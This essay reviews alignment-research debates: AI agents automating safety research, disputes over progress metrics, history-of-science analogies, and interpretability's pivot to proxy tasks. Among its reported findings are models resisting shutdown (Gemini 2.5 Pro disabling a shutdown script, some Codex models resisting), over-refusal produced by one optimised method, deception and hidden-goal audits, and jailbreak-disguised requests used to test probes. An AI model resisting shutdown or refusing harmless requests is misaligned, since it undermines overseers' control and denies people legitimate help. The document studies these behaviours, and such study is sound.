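Almost all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. On deception, the difference between the middle method and the winner is within the noise. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, or they may have been too small to become much safer. Returns may also have continued at a slower rate, which a comparison of four methods can't rule out. Even so, a higher score near the top of the ranking was weak evidence of a safer model.

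The methods passed the check on general ability, but the models got worse at following precise instructions, such as a required format, in all ten cases. In five cases, their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The methods still passed because the test was small and could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability was unchanged.

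The August study therefore solves part of the transfer problem, by showing that agents can find training methods that also work on tests they did not optimise, if they have several different tests to optimise. But the researchers chose each hidden benchmark to measure the same mechanism as the visible ones. The deception tests, for instance, covered only models that lie under pressure, which may need different treatment from models that lie because a user told them to. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning.

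They also did not return to weak-to-strong supervision, so the April method's failure on a production model remains unexplained. The April agents were looking for a general way to learn from a flawed supervisor, whereas the August agents were treating known faults one at a time. The researcher in Marks's imagined conversation would still want to know whether these methods do anything about a fault nobody has listed.

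The researchers made a start on larger models and on several faults at once by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agent needed only about 2,400 examples. But it was optimising the Petri score in this trial, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten failures they measured and does not directly apply to overall alignment.

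### Twenty-eight human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people submitted a written proposal and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic therefore views the result "less as a direct comparison" than as support for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. According to the paper, the agents' figure is also biased upwards, and researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

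The company's most striking figures don't compare like with like. On deception, agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent. The first figure is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the second is an average of six people's proposals, good and bad. Claude's best method scored only 20 per cent higher than the best human proposal.

Lack of feedback probably hurt the human researchers badly. On three of the seven failures, none of their ideas scored above zero once the ability check was applied. A geometric mean gives zero to a promising method that fails on one benchmark, and a researcher who saw that score might fix the fault in an afternoon. This fits Marks's point about mid-project feedback, although the study didn't test what people would do with the same feedback.

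The best human and agent ideas for reducing deception were very similar. Both trained the model to give the answer it would normally give without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The agents usually refined published approaches in this way. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique.

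The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same literature, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas altogether.

### Research without a score

Many questions in AI research have no benchmark to optimise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two questions from papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for spreadsheet-like data receives data unlike the kind it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. Those papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference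 submission.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in Anthropic's August study. They did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, got poor results and moved on to something less interesting. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that the detector it had been asked for offered no advantage, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

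AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better experiment. An agent told by a reviewer that its data are unsuitable still doesn't know which of many possible changes would produce a good paper. In Anthropic's studies, by contrast, an agent could make a change, see the score and keep whatever helped.

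Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To check whether their software had caused the failures, they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and most of the failures recurred. They have not yet tested the strongest models available.

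The contrast with Anthropic's studies isn't a controlled comparison, because Kirgis and colleagues judged one paper per question against the standard of a top conference, while Anthropic could keep the best of many attempts. It is also unclear how closely alignment research resembles the two questions Kirgis and colleagues used. Still, the same model succeeded at raising scores but failed at deciding what evidence would answer a question, and an alignment researcher has to do both.

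### Has evaluation become the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues concluded in April that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. If agents can easily raise any score, the scarce skill is choosing which scores are worth improving. Anthropic says more cautiously that evaluation "could become" the core bottleneck, and notes that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

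The August results support the claim for problems of that kind. Whether a method worked elsewhere depended on the number of benchmarks, while supplying human ideas made little difference. The evaluations also took a lot of human judgement. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers by hand to check whether it measured the intended behaviour.

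The researchers also had to anticipate unwanted ways for a score to rise. In one experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method the researchers accepted scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but they rejected it because a separate check showed that it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

Wen and colleagues' claim that carrying out research is ceasing to be the bottleneck is much weaker for open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had reasonable first ideas, and reviewers consistently recognised that their papers were inadequate. The agents still failed, because they couldn't redesign the research when it went wrong. A better evaluation might have helped, but the immediate difficulty was carrying out the research.

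If the claim holds for problems that have scores, it helps both sides of the dispute. Marks can point out that a good metric now leads to far more progress than it did when only people could work on it. But the junior researcher he imagined, building tools to raise a standard score, would be competing with agents that cost $4 to $22 an hour. That would leave people to decide what to measure, which is close to what Ngo wants junior researchers to do, because it requires them to understand misalignment. Wen and colleagues similarly hope to hand well-specified problems to agents so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier research.

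In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Bowkis and several others at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that better benchmarks would still leave the hardest step undone. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Raising PGR is a crisp task, but deciding what a high PGR implies about a future system is fuzzy, and people may be systematically wrong about it without finding out. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

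Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their own task is comparatively safe to automate, because it uses a benchmark instead of fallible human judgment to determine whether a method works. That is true of the search for methods, but a person still has to decide whether success on ten sets of benchmarks is a good reason to trust a model.

Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose five tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about three times in 10,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it 20 per cent of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make such shared errors more common, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to miss the same things. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods,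 checked the code, and conducted and judged the Petri audits. Some of the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules instead, so at least part of the evidence is more independent.

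## Does science advance through disagreement, and would alignment?

Deciding how far to trust a set of benchmarks takes the kind of judgement Ngo wants junior researchers to develop. He thinks they develop it by disagreeing with one another and checking their ideas against experiments, and that a shared metric would hinder this. He bases his argument on the history and philosophy of science, which only partly support him.

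### Ngo's argument

According to Ngo, the largest advances in science change a field's basic concepts, and with them the questions people ask, so nobody can say beforehand which of the old questions they will answer. He thinks predicting which unsolved problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory, and that the same goes for special relativity in physics. He objects to choosing some unsolved problems in advance as the standard for future work, though not to keeping a list of them. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, he argues, they would have lost most of the progress that followed, because they had no idea which numbers mattered.

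Marks complains about the lack of feedback before publication. Ngo replies that experiments provide plenty and that great researchers can judge the quality of their own work. He argues that science works mainly because scientists stopped expecting their peers to supervise them and checked their work against observation instead. The only metric he accepts for science is the ability to make powerful new predictions in general. He calls the work engineering once someone specifies which predictions it should make.

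Ngo therefore sees most of the problems on Marks's list as healthy. Newcomers are right to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing and false confidence would make their research worse. They should disagree and follow whichever research bets they believe in, or whichever come with the best mentors, because evaluating research is the main skill they have to learn. Ngo even sees a good side to the field's difficulty in growing, since a field that is progressing quickly always has concepts that newcomers struggle to follow. Einstein's thought experiments about riding on a beam of light would have confused outsiders too.

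The point about growth is the weakest of these. A field can also be hard to enter because its members are confused, and Ngo himself says that alignment is confusing.

Ngo's example of a field that took the wrong path is machine learning. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a similar history, in which early AI researchers tried to develop a theory of cognition and most of their successors have given up trying to understand minds. But it adds that the early researchers failed. So the field tried open-ended science for a few decades before it turned to benchmarks. Ngo could fairly answer that this is not long for a new science. Still, the history doesn't show that researchers would understand artificial minds by now if they had ignored benchmark scores.

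### Marks's replies

Marks considers scientific understanding and measurement compatible. He argues that the best way to prove an insight is real is to use it to solve a problem nobody else can solve. His example is the atomic physicists of 1945, who caused a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

The example is a good one, but it also helps Ngo, because a number can confirm an insight and still be useless for finding it. The plutonium in the first nuclear test released more than three million times as much energy per gram as TNT, so nobody could doubt that the physicists had understood something. But if explosives researchers had adopted energy per gram as their progress metric in 1930, they would have spent the decade improving chemicals. The discoveries behind the bomb came from people who were studying neutrons and atomic nuclei for other reasons,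 and whose work would have scored nothing on that metric for years.

Marks accepts part of this. He likes to build a test problem after he has an insight, when he knows what he wants to validate. He thinks specifying problems in advance is even better, because they can then guide a whole field, but he concedes that a paradigm change may make them irrelevant.

He also points out that Ngo's argument applies to any concrete problem, with or without a metric. A conceptual revolution could make the problem "explain why models flatter their users" as obsolete as an auditing score. Ngo is happy to keep lists of unsolved problems, so he needs a separate reason to distrust metrics. One possible reason is that a metric fixes what counts as a solution before anyone has found one, while an unsolved problem usually leaves that open. Marks describes his auditing score as a special kind of concrete problem,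 general enough for every auditing researcher to work on and able to register small gains over many years. Those features would make a good score valuable, but they would also let a bad one mislead many people for a long time.

Finally, Marks thinks that Ngo mistakes the symptoms of an immature field for virtues. Uncertain newcomers and endless arguments about research bets may be normal in a field without a paradigm, but Marks is clearly right that this doesn't make it bad to find out which bets are succeeding. How the uncertainty ends also matters, though. Fisher removed the reason for the quarrel in 1918 by showing how Mendel's factors could produce Weldon's smooth variation. A committee could have ended the quarrel in 1902 by ruling that only statistical measurements counted, and newcomers would have been just as sure what to do. Marks hopes his metric would give researchers real information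 about their methods, as Fisher did, while Ngo expects it to work more like the committee's ruling.

### Kuhn on the value of agreement

Kuhn would have agreed with Ngo that the greatest advances change a field's concepts, but he did not think open disagreement was the usual way to reach them. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he described the many competing schools that studied light before Newton, and called the net result of their work "something less than science". People who agree on the foundations can take them for granted and spend their time on precise measurements and long calculations that would otherwise seem pointless.

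Kuhn thought this detailed work prepares the way for revolutions. He wrote that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm," because people with no definite expectations have nothing to be surprised by. In a 1959 lecture, *The Essential Tension*, he told a conference on scientific talent that flexible, open-minded thinking was only half of what research needed. He believed that people who overturn a tradition have usually trained deeply in it.

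He also qualified the idea that new theories can't be compared numerically with old ones. He thought a new paradigm wins converts most easily when its quantitative predictions are strikingly better. His example was Johannes Kepler's tables of planetary positions, which were so much more accurate than earlier ones that they helped convert astronomers to a Sun-centred system.

Kepler is also the hero of Arthur Koestler's *The Sleepwalkers* (1959), which Ngo recommends as a guide to his thinking. Koestler portrays great astronomers as people who often stumbled on their discoveries without quite knowing what they were doing. Kepler began by believing that the five regular solids determined the spacing of the planets, and no funding committee would have planned his route from there to elliptical orbits. His research was unplanned in the way Ngo favors, but he still relied on measurement to detect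 his error. He abandoned a theory of Mars after years of work because it disagreed with some observations by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width.

Kuhn therefore supports Ngo less than Ngo's use of his terms suggests. Kuhn thought a young science has to get through disagreement over fundamentals, and he valued such disagreement mainly in a crisis, when a community spreads its risks by splitting between rival theories. He doesn't give Marks much support either. In Kuhn's history, scientists come to agree after an achievement impresses them, and alignment researchers cannot produce such an achievement by deciding in advance how they would score it.

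### Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds

Astronomers found one of the most famous anomalies in physics in the way Kuhn described. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves too. Measured from Earth, it moves by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). About 5,025 of these arise because the Earth's axis wobbles, which shifts the reference point for the measurement. The pull of the other planets accounts for another 532. Newton's theory could not explain the remaining 43, less than 1 per cent of the total. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported an excess of 38 arcseconds in 1859, and the American Simon Newcomb revised it to 43 in 1882. Astronomers noticed the excess only because they trusted Newton's law enough to calculate the pull of every planet.

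In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that Newton's law was very slightly wrong. Newton's force of gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Hall replaced the exponent 2 with 2 + δ, where δ is a tiny number. On a nearly circular orbit this moves the perihelion by about 180° × δ, or 648,000 × δ arcseconds, each time the planet goes round. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so matching the observations requires

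648,000 × 415 × δ = 43

which gives δ ≈ 0.00000016 and an exponent of about 2.00000016. The match was perfect because Hall had chosen the exponent to produce it. Newcomb provisionally adopted the idea in 1895.

Einstein reached the same number in November 1915 by a different route. In his general theory of relativity, gravity is a curvature of space and time, and a planet's perihelion moves in each orbit by

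6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. People had already measured all of these quantities for other purposes. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century, and it contains nothing that Einstein could adjust to improve the result.

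If astronomers had ranked theories by their error on Mercury, Hall and Einstein would have tied. The theories differ elsewhere. These are the extra movements that they imply, in arcseconds a century:

| | Hall's exponent | General relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | 17 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 10 | 3.8 |
| Moon (closest point to the Earth) | about 140 | about 2 |

The Moon's motion alone refuted Hall's proposal. In 1903 Ernest Brown, who had calculated that motion far more precisely than anyone before him, ruled out an extra movement of the size Hall's proposal implied. Einstein's theory also made a prediction unrelated to orbits, that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.7 arcseconds. British astronomers reported a result close to this after the eclipse of 1919.

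Even without the Moon and the eclipse, Einstein's match was better evidence than Hall's. Suppose Hall could have found an exponent to fit any excess between 0 and 100 arcseconds, all these values were equally likely beforehand, and astronomers could measure the excess to within 2 arcseconds either way. Before Hall chose his exponent, his law gave the observed result a 4 per cent chance, while Einstein's theory made it almost certain. By Bayes' rule, the match should raise the odds of Einstein's theory relative to Hall's by a factor of about 1/0.04 = 25.

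Hall treated the number 43 as a target and adjusted his law until he hit it, while Einstein used it mostly as a test. Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's motion, but he built his theory on other considerations and then calculated what followed. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso worked out that an earlier version of the theory gave only 18 arcseconds, but Einstein kept working on that version for two more years. When he gave it up, he listed the poor result for Mercury as one of several reasons. A junior physicist whose job was to get closer to 43 would have dropped Einstein's approach in 1913.

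A longer list of test cases wouldn't necessarily have helped. Newcomb had found other discrepancies among the inner planets, including one in the orbit of Venus. In 1906 the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger accounted for both Mercury and Venus by proposing clouds of matter around the Sun whose densities he could choose. General relativity doesn't explain the Venus discrepancy, which was probably an error in the data. Judges who counted solved discrepancies would have ranked Seeliger above Einstein. The episode is good evidence for Ngo's claim that nobody can list in advance which problems a new theory should solve.

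Mercury also partly supports Marks's view. The excess was a concrete, quantitative problem that astronomers had known about for 56 years. It survived the change of paradigm, and solving it helped to persuade people that Einstein was right. But the example suggests using such a number to test theories that people developed for other reasons, rather than making it the aim of everyone's work. Alignment researchers can partly recreate that situation with tests that nobody has used for tuning. The hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's August 2026 study tested the agents' methods roughly as the Moon tested Hall's law, except that the researchers had to choose the benchmarks beforehand, whereas nobody had set the Moon aside as a test of gravity's exponent.

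### Strevens's iron rule

Ngo's other authority is the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) attributes the success of science to what he calls the iron rule. The rule requires scientists to settle disagreements by empirical testing, which means finding an observation that one hypothesis can explain and its rival can't. It covers only official argument, such as papers in journals. In private, scientists can follow their sense of beauty, their religion or a grudge, and they need not agree on which theory is plausible or how much a given result should count. But only evidence can win the official argument, so ambitious scientists spend years collecting it, including tiny and tedious measurements nobody would otherwise make. Over time, this evidence rules out wrong theories.

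This supports much of what Ngo says. Under the iron rule, rival bets do no harm, and a majority of one's peers has no authority over what is true. Kuhn attributed scientists' patient work to a shared paradigm. Strevens credits the iron rule with motivating it, so in his account a science doesn't need agreement on theory.

Science still needs agreement on procedure. The iron rule is itself a consensus, and peers enforce it when they reject papers that argue from elegance or philosophy. Strevens calls the rule irrational in one respect, because it excludes considerations that might be relevant. Ngo's claim that science works because scientists discarded supervision by their peers is too strong, because they gave up supervising one another's conclusions but became very strict about what counts as an argument. Defending a new theory of misalignment by its conceptual depth alone would break the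 rule.

A progress metric is even stricter than the iron rule, because it fixes the deciding observation for everyone in advance. Under the iron rule, anyone may propose one, even long after the theories exist, as Brown did with the Moon. On this point Strevens is closer to Ngo than to Marks. But his account also requires that people who disagree can find an observation that separates their theories and have the resources to make it, and that condition matters for alignment.

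### Claims that are expensive to check

A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, doubted that alignment meets this condition. The commenter first observed that in most sciences it is much easier to check a theory than to invent one. Many people who could not have devised general relativity could measure a star's position during an eclipse. Scientists can therefore ignore their peers' opinions, because a bad theory will fail a test that its critics can run.

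If claims about alignment are hard to check, experiments will mainly help people who can already produce good theories. Everyone else will be unable to tell whether a result confirms or refutes a theory, and will have to rely on social evidence, such as the reputation of the person making the claim. Ngo's field of independent thinkers will then end up deferring to a few leaders, because only those leaders can assess one another's predictions. The commenter's remedy is to make alignment research easier to verify, which is what Marks is trying to do.

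The commenter adds that alignment researchers mostly want AI systems to have certain properties, and need to understand the systems only well enough to achieve that. How far engineers can get without that understanding is a separate question. The commenter also thinks Ngo undervalues having many people work on a problem, because other physicists would eventually have found general relativity without Einstein.

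This is the most serious objection to Ngo, because it accepts his account of science but denies that alignment resembles the sciences he has in mind. Its strength depends on how hard alignment claims are to check. As Chen and colleagues point out, public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures. But researchers can only count the failures they recognise. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers have so far met the easy version of the problem, since anyone can verify that the misaligned models found up to now are misaligned. A post by Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, expresses uncertainty about whether existing assessment techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model roughly a year after it was written.

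The objection is also a problem for metrics. If only a few experts can tell whether a theory of misalignment is right, only a few can tell whether a test measures misalignment. A shared test at least lets them examine one set of flawed models once, instead of assessing every paper that claims a better auditing tool. That saves a lot of effort if they get the test right, but if they get it wrong, every later paper that uses the test repeats their mistake.

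### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Some alignment claims are much easier to check than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. He is asking whether AI systems could take over the work, but his categories are just as useful for deciding where disagreements resolve themselves.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, regardless of how much thought went into it. In what he calls number-go-up research, evaluators mainly check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, a term he uses more loosely than Kuhn, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new, testable predictions, and whether the math is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or proofs, so they can only think and argue about the work. His standard examples are philosophy and predictions about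 the distant future. Relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it.

Carlsmith finds all three kinds of evaluation relevant to AI, and classes much of alignment research as normal science. His examples include Anthropic's 2025 auditing game and early experiments on weak-to-strong supervision. Work on both has since moved towards number-go-up research, through AuditBench and the agents that optimised PGR. He thinks this kind of alignment research has better experimental access to its subject than biology or physics, because researchers can read and alter everything inside a model and run experiments at computer speed.

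Other alignment research is conceptual. Carlsmith's examples include early proposals for supervising AI through debate, attempts to define agency mathematically, descriptions of how an AI system might become dangerous, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. He thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating such work. Disagreements in philosophy and politics last far longer than those in empirical science, although philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they reject the conclusions.

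Ngo's picture of science fits the middle category well. Researchers who disagree about why a model cheats can design an experiment to show which of them is wrong, so pursuing rival hypotheses wastes little effort and may turn up something unexpected. The LessWrong objection is strongest against conceptual research, where a mistaken school of thought can last for generations. But nobody can write a trustworthy metric for conceptual research either, because that would require the same missing test. The objection is therefore a reason to make conceptual claims testable, but only sometimes a reason to reduce testable claims to scores.

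Carlsmith notes that ideas about deceptive AI and about supervising stronger systems began as pure theory and became open to experiment as models improved. A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* described the same process in established sciences. Some people have the judgement to recognise a good idea from hints and indirect evidence, and they collect more direct evidence until even their least perceptive colleagues have to accept it, as supporters of plate tectonics did. The reader argued that philosophers have no such way to end an argument, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them get promoted and hire others like themselves. The reader thought Carlsmith should have dropped his categories and just discussed how easy progress is to verify. Carlsmith accepted that this is what ultimately matters, but wanted to keep track of what makes verification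 easy, above all experiments and formal proof.

### When the measurement is the problem

Another reader thought Carlsmith underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The reader wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release to signal to one another, and found published figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. A strict empiricist would repeat both experiments, get both numbers again, and might conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. The reader thought one group had measured something else without realising it. The chemicals may leave the gap between two cells well before a cell reabsorbs them.

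Both measurements are repeatable, so more data of the same kind won't resolve the conflict. Someone has to ask what the experiment measures. Some alignment experiments probably have the same fault, though nobody knows yet which ones. Ren and colleagues found that several safety benchmarks mainly tracked how capable a model was, which makes this plausible.

Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a great deal of conceptual thinking, but he answered that once someone suggests that the chemicals leave the gap before cells reabsorb them, an experiment can probably check the suggestion. The reader was not satisfied, because one can usually verify a reviewer's claim that a paper is missing a particular idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing. The reader was thinking of AI reviewers, which sometimes praise a confused model of a problem without mentioning the confusion, but human reviewers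 can miss things too.

Alignment audits have the same asymmetry. An auditor who finds a hidden goal can often demonstrate it, whereas an auditor who finds nothing has only weak evidence that there was nothing to find. This is a reason to value auditors who start from different ideas about how a model might go wrong, because each may look where the others did not. Marks's test could still score teams on the planted flaws they find, whatever theory they use, as long as the flaws were varied enough that no single theory found them all.

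Carlsmith replied that other fields face the same difficulty. Engineers who ask an AI system for a better network design also can't be sure that it has suggested the best one it could. But they can keep their current design and wait for a better one, whereas a company that misses a dangerous flaw may not get another chance. In another comment on the essay, a reader drew a similar contrast between AI development and alignment generally, and added that developers can ultimately check their progress by revenue, while alignment researchers depend on human judgements that may be faulty. Carlsmith said he basically agreed. Ngo's reliance on real-world feedback is therefore safer for experiments on today's models than for claims about systems nobody has built.

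### Testing the judges

Carlsmith proposes to study how well people judge conceptual work by using cases where somebody knows the answer. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether a method such as debate between AI systems helps those readers catch them. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to recover them with the model's help. They could also have models predict events that happened after their training data ended, then check the predictions against what happened.

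These experiments would produce scores, which Marks should welcome, and would measure whether people can tell good research from bad, which Ngo cares about. They share a weakness with auditing games, since a mistake invented for a test may be easier to spot than one a whole field has made. Carlsmith acknowledges that such tests are harder to run in the subjects most like conceptual alignment research, where people have less access to the truth and agree less on what good work is.

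He expects that the full path to safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will require conceptual research that nobody can test at the time. He is cautiously optimistic that experiments like today's will be most of what is needed for the nearer goal of building an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best people. Even then, someone would have to combine many separate results into a judgement that the system is safe to use, which he thinks is partly a conceptual task. The people making that judgement would have good reason to seek out colleagues who disagree, but they could not count on an experiment to settle the argument before they had to decide.

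## Why did interpretability researchers split over measurable tasks?

This dispute has already changed what people work on in interpretability, the part of alignment research that studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Many researchers hoped eventually to reverse-engineer whole models, as a programmer might recover a program from its machine code. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up this goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision and recommends that researchers pick problems that matter for safety and measure their progress on concrete tasks. Ngo objected to the reasoning, and Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal. But Gao wants metrics too, so the split is partly over which metrics to use and how long to wait for results.

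### A score that was hard to interpret

Nanda's team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. As a language model reads each word, its internal state is a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list rarely stands for one idea, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and packs many concepts into the same ones. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activation x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

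x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the model's internal activity, called a feature, which ideally corresponds to an idea people can recognise. Each f is the strength of that feature and is zero or positive. In a simple version, training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The error term keeps the combination close to the original activation. The other term pushes most of the strengths to zero, so a person has only a few features to read. Researchers choose λ to balance accuracy against simplicity.

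An obvious score is therefore how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the activation with a given number of features. One way to measure accuracy is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse its predictions get. Suppose the model's average prediction error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activation erased, and 2.4 with the reconstruction in its place. The reconstruction removes 7.6 of the 8 points of error that erasing the activation added, so the autoencoder scores 95 per cent. A better design might score 97 per cent.

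Nobody knew how much such an improvement mattered. Google DeepMind found designs with better scores but couldn't say how small the error had to be, or what an autoencoder with a given error could be used for. The missing 3 per cent might be noise or might include an idea an auditor needed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda called these scores "pretty mediocre metrics" and said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

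The reconstruction score needs no human judges and registers small improvements, as the Center for AI Safety recommends. But the team lacked evidence that a better score made the tool more useful.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to the same team, went looking for that evidence. They wanted a task that one could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose to detect whether a user's request was harmful. A common tool for this is a linear probe, which gives each number in the activation a weight and adds up the results:

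score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, and the probe flags a request if its score is high enough. Smith and colleagues compared ordinary linear probes with probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because an ordinary probe may rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

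The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the harmful requests were disguised by jailbreaks, including two that were not in the training data. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information that mattered for this task. The researchers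 could not have learned this from a reconstruction score alone.

Smith and colleagues did not think this experiment alone justified a change of direction, but others were getting similar results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that autoencoders looked promising for several jobs, such as spotting poor-quality data, but that simpler methods worked about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to that study, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Other groups had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer them.

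Autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues notice that formatting, such as a closing bracket, revealed the answer in part of their data. Nanda thinks autoencoders are good for suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on, but work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. His team stopped prioritizing them because it thought the field had invested more in them than these uses justified.

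Only one metric had therefore failed, and the team responded by choosing others. The episode supports Marks's and Ngo's shared view that a bad metric can do harm, since researchers spent months on a score whose usefulness they hadn't checked. It also shows that leaders can still steer a field that has a metric. One commenter on the announcement blamed the long dominance of ambitious interpretability on a culture of "genius worship", and thought anyone could have foreseen the result.

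### North Stars and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind now recommends that researchers start from a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of highly capable AI go well. Researchers usually can't study it directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that shows whether they are getting closer. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

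For example, developers can't always remove misleading patterns from training data, such as hints to a capable model that it is being trained. One North Star is to control what a model learns despite such hints. As a proxy task, two researchers supervised by the team trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue and tried, without changing the data, to stop it from learning the cue. After several methods failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept. Their goal stayed fixed, but they still had to explore to find a method.

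The team also advises trying simple methods first. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning instead of examining its internal activity. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

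The team still leaves room for curiosity-driven work. It suggests that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that can confirm what they found. If they haven't found such a task, they may extend the period once. The confirmation should not depend on interpretability concepts. For example, showing that steering the model changes how often it attempts blackmail is stronger evidence than saying that a feature seems to represent awareness of being tested.

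One project compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and backtracked. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally triggered backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody could have chosen this test at the start of the project, because the researchers formed the hypothesis only after comparing the models.

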